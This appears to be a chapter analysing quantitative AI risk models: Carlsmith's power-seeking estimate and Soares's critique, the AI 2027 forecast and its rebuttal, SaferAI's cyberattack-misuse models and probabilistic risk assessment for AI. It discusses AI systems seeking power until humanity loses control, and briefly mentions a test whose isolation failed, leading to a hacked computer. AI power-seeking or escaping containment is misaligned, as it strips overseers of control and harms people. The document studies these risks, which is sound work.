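Researchers outside the AI companies also build risk models, and they put their judgments in numbers more often than the companies do. They have no product to release, so they don't share a developer's interest in a low rating, but the result can still help or hurt them. A high estimate strengthens a campaign group's case for regulation and makes a grantmaker's funding of research on the risk look wiser. A sceptic who has called the danger exaggerated would rather not publish one. Forecasters can win readers with an alarming date, but they lose credibility if it passes without the predicted event. Other modellers mainly want people to adopt their method, so an interesting result may matter more to them than a high or low one.

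Affiliation alone is weak evidence of motive, because people often join organisations that already share their views. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may take a job at a safety group and then publish a high estimate of the risk that they would have reached anyway.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk.

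His argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The table also includes figures from a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

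| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
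| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two to his original 5% estimate for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. He had already called the 5% unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

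The result also depends on the cutoff date and on which catastrophes are counted. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says that a later date would raise the estimate. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, or in which AI goes wrong without seeking power. His 5% therefore covers only part of the existential risk from AI.

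Carlsmith disclosed a possible source of bias. He discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom worried about AI, and he had chosen to work on the subject because he worried too. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult.

### Does the chain understate the risk?

Soares thinks splitting a prediction into many required steps tends to make the final probability too low, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid giving any step a probability near 100%. If they give each step about 50%, the final probability is about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between the two, and Soares suspects it mostly reflects the number of steps.

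Soares adds that the later probabilities should usually be very high, because if the early steps happen as the argument predicts, whatever caused them has probably made the later ones more likely too. Carlsmith partly agreed. He had been thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage may be much closer to losing control altogether than he had assumed.

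Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the close agreement with his six-premise result isn't independent support. But Soares used his own probabilities in both versions, so we can change the structure and the numbers separately, which nobody managed with the sponsored drug models.

| | Six premises | Three premises |
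|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's probabilities | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Soares's probabilities | 69% | 77% |

Halving the number of premises changes either man's answer by only about a tenth, while switching from one man's probabilities to the other's changes it by a factor of 13 or more. That gap builds up across the six premises, since the two men never differ by more than a factor of 2.4 on any one of them. On this evidence, the answer depends far more on the probabilities than on the model's structure.

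However, Soares objects that the structure influences which numbers people choose. The comparison can't rule that out, because both men knew roughly what they believed before they filled in the premises. A better test would randomly give some people three premises and others six, as psychologists did with the fault trees for a car. Soares's own figures move in the direction he predicts, from 77% to 69%, though he describes them as quick guesses.

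Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require many steps. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should get a low probability. The modeller has to judge how many separate things an argument needs, and Carlsmith thinks three is close to the minimum for the argument for AI risk: AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

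### Adding another route

Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. In one of his examples, safe systems turn out to be fairly easy to build, but somebody still gets it wrong. His figures allow an estimate of how much this route would add to the total.

The chance that the first two premises hold and the third fails is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31%. Suppose (this figure is invented) that in a tenth of those cases a careless developer's system still does $1 trillion of damage, and that the last two premises keep their probabilities. The extra route then contributes

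$$0.312 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 1.2\%$$

The third premise can't be both true and false, so the two routes never overlap and their probabilities add, giving 6.3% instead of 5.1%. The invented 10% would have to be 43% to double the original 5.1%, which is about two-thirds of the 65% that Carlsmith gives when safe systems are hard to build. An extra route therefore matters a great deal only if it is nearly as dangerous as the original one. Similarly, most single pathways at the waterworks hardly changed its total. Carlsmith doubts that the routes he missed account for as much as half of the risk.

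Soares also showed that a chain can make survival look unlikely instead. His example assumed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without one of the three, so the result depends mostly on whether all of them are necessary. The result of Carlsmith's own chain also depends on whether all its steps are necessary.

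It is hard to find a motive in Carlsmith's choice of structure. If Soares is right, the chain lowered an estimate that Carlsmith's employer, as a funder of work on the problem, might have preferred to be high. A low estimate could also have served the employer, since a modest figure may persuade doubtful readers better than an extreme one, but by that reasoning either result would be evidence of a motive. Soares's high figures were consistent with his institute's years of warnings about the danger, but that doesn't make them wrong.

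### Added barriers and sceptical arguments

A sceptic can lower the estimate by adding conditions. Suppose he argues that a catastrophe also requires governments to ignore earlier accidents, developers to fail to correct the fault, and defenders to fail to contain the system. If he gives each of these a probability of 70%, Carlsmith's estimate falls from 5.1% to 1.8%.

But Carlsmith's premises already allow for most of this. He gives a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, partly because he expects smaller failures first, which people may respond to, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The 60% chance that the fifth is false covers the possibility that people regain control after serious damage. Adding the three barriers therefore counts the same protection twice. The sceptic could legitimately add them only after raising the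 probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises to remove that protection.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to mathematical results that people use to argue that AI will seek power. The results concern instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving a wide variety of goals, so agents with very different goals will seek it. The models he examines include one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and one by Turner and colleagues, so Soares has earlier work of his own to defend in this debate.

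If Thorstad's challenges succeed, a reader should give less weight to those theorems, but how much the risk estimate falls depends on what else supports it. Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a mathematical measure of their goals. A reader who halved the 40% probability of the third premise because of Thorstad's challenges would get an overall risk of 2.6%, while one who had never relied on the theorems might leave the premise at 40%. A sceptic who took the failure of a proof to mean that there was no risk would make the same mistake as an operator who refutes one pathway and ignores the others. Thorstad's title makes a much weaker claim. His criticism was published by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre known for research on the long-term future, which is another reason not to infer people's conclusions from their affiliations.

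### A growth curve that nearly fixes the date

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a statistical forecast to support its dates. The forecast estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It does not estimate how likely AI is to harm anyone. The story brought nearly a million visitors to the project's website within weeks, so the project had a reputation at stake.

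The simpler of the forecast's two methods extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do, measured by the time the task takes a person. It used the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, starting at 15 minutes, and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

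The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out an odd property of the faster curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$T_0 + (1-\alpha)T_0 + (1-\alpha)^2T_0 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}$$

If the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029, whatever AI can do at the start and however hard the target is.

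The two main forecasters disagreed about the length of tasks a superhuman coder would need to handle. Eli Lifland put it at 10 years and his colleague at 1.5 months. The table shows that this difference matters little on the faster curve. It assumes 167 working hours per month and omits the speedup that the forecast added for AI's help with research.

| Start and target | Doublings | With a steady doubling time | With each doubling 10% shorter |
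|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the project's own simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. This supports the criticism of the curve, but the curve didn't determine the whole forecast, because more than half the probability was on other curves. The date also depends heavily on the two parameters in the formula. If each doubling were only 5% shorter than the one before, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45, yet the original forecast gave no uncertainty range for this percentage.

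The project preferred a more complicated method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human on a set of research tasks. The project showed a curve fitted to past scores, but its simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. This resembles a risk assessment that shows a fault tree beside a total risk estimate reached by judgment.

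Past data couldn't settle which curve was right. titotal fitted six curves to 11 measurements, each with an argument for keeping or ignoring certain points, and the resulting dates for superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never. The "never" curve levels off at tasks of 10 hours, a limit that titotal called arbitrary. Choosing that curve determines the forecast as much as choosing the accelerating curve does, because no later measurement below 10 hours could bring the target within reach. titotal endorsed none of the six.

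An unrestricted fit to the research-task scores was even less reliable. It implied a maximum score for AI of about 0.5, which AI had almost reached, on a scale where known solutions score 1. The researchers reasonably rejected that limit and had assumed a maximum of 2. The choice of maximum largely determines whether AI ever reaches the best human's score, which they put at 1.5.

### What the authors changed

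Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. He conceded several mistakes, promised corrections and awarded titotal $500 under the project's bounty for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical results. They also stopped using the shorter delay between training models and releasing them as an argument for accelerating growth. As titotal had shown, shorter delays make progress look faster than it really is.

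Lifland accepted that the AI 2027 forecasters' choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but he still thought some acceleration plausible because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years might be easier than going from one day to ten. He said that even someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should give more than a 10% chance to superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The forecasters also argued that leaving out important influences for lack of data would make a forecast worse. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a model must match past data.

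Lifland had revised the model by early June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. The new version used a range for how much each doubling shortened and usually started the acceleration later. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. About 90% of its simulated futures included accelerating growth at some point, which titotal thought nobody had justified. Lifland later added to his reply that further changes prompted by the critique might move the median significantly.

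In the exchange, Lifland said he had tried not to adjust the parameters to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also hesitated to add a prominent warning that many parameters were guesses, because outsiders might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He acknowledged that this "might be motivated reasoning toward the choice I made before". But he and Kokotajlo both changed their own expected dates because of the model, and Kokotajlo moved his later, to 2028. They would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted only support for the story.

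The critic, titotal, wasn't neutral either, and reports having first planned to dismiss the project and wait for its predictions to fail. But the formula for the curve is correct no matter who noticed it, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. Both sides could run the same code, so they could settle many points within days. A reader who saw only the story and its graphs would have had much more trouble finding the curve's 45-month limit.

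### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Models of cyberattacks can be based on more past experience than models of an AI takeover. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyberattack models for the organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. SaferAI wants the AI industry to adopt quantitative risk assessment, as the nuclear power industry did, so it has a stake in showing that the method works.

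The team chose its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which it expected AI to help attackers more than negligibly.

The main result was that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Under the last of these rules, however, the team had already excluded scenarios in which it expected no increase. The result therefore shows little about how many kinds of attack AI makes worse, and it could overstate how common AI's effect is among familiar attacks. The rules about past attacks and realism work in the opposite direction, because they could exclude new attacks that AI makes possible. For example, the team dropped amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out, but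 a sufficiently capable AI might enable them to.

Other limits push the estimates in both directions. The models count only economic losses, although the team notes that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The team assumes that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous abilities, so the estimates leave out the benefit of developers' safeguards. In the baseline, AI gives attackers no significant help.

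Within each scenario, the attacker must succeed at every step in the model. The team included only steps whose failure would ruin the attack, and sometimes allowed several ways to complete a step, which answers part of Soares's objection to chains. Each step's probability is also conditional on success at the previous one. But the team gave up mapping the many possible paths through a particular network because that would have required too many estimates, and the model doesn't count partial success.

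The experts' influence on the structure varied. Four cybersecurity experts helped develop and refine the list of scenarios. One expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted his changes to the values. The team asked 43 experts to help estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed. They worked on only one model, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. They estimated the values of its existing factors at different levels of AI ability, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again.

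They also didn't estimate steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This saved time, and a single such step can't improve by more than a factor of 1.18. But in a hypothetical attack with five such steps, raising them all from 85% to 100% would multiply the chance of success by 2.25. As with pathways that analysts screen out one at a time, the team would also need to bound the combined effect of the steps it left out.

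For the other eight models, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransom model, which had both human and AI estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. With the same model structure, the human experts' estimates produced much larger increases in total risk than the AI's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

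The same method may partly explain why AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies. Claude cited clumsy AI tools as a reason for lower values, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. When a baseline includes a small chance of enormous losses, narrowing the range lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

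Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions. Their estimates for then-current AI are based on test scores from October 2025, so they don't reflect later models. They hope that publishing numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. This works well for the number of attackers, but an expert who thinks the dangerous scenario is one the model left out has no number to dispute. The published selection rules are more useful in that case, because the expert can see which rule excluded the scenario.

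### Bringing probabilistic risk assessment to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, proposes a more general procedure. Assessors search for hazards by working through different aspects of an AI system. They then trace chains of causes forwards, from a hazard to the harm it could do, and backwards, from a harm to its possible causes. They use a workbook to carry out the assessment, and the method includes guidance on recording their reasoning.

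Working backwards from the harm is the most promising protection against a selective list of initiating events. An assessor who starts with the waterworks' known faults may never think of maintenance, but one who starts with chlorine beyond the fence has to ask how else it could have got there. In an AI assessment, starting from a stranger's hacked computer might lead the assessor to a test whose isolation had failed, which is the initiating event that developers overlooked before the incidents of 2026. An assessor who took the isolation for granted could still miss it.

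Even a systematic search requires somebody to decide which aspects to examine and when to stop, because nobody can list every possible hazard and the method only samples them. Like any published list of assumptions, the workbook covers only what its users thought of, so it is useful mainly if outsiders can read it and add rows.

Agreement between this method and SaferAI's wouldn't be fully independent confirmation either. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks Wisakanto among its advisers and reviewers, while stating that their help doesn't imply endorsement. Experts in a small field naturally read each other's drafts. This probably improves the work, but it also makes two teams more likely to leave out the same thing.
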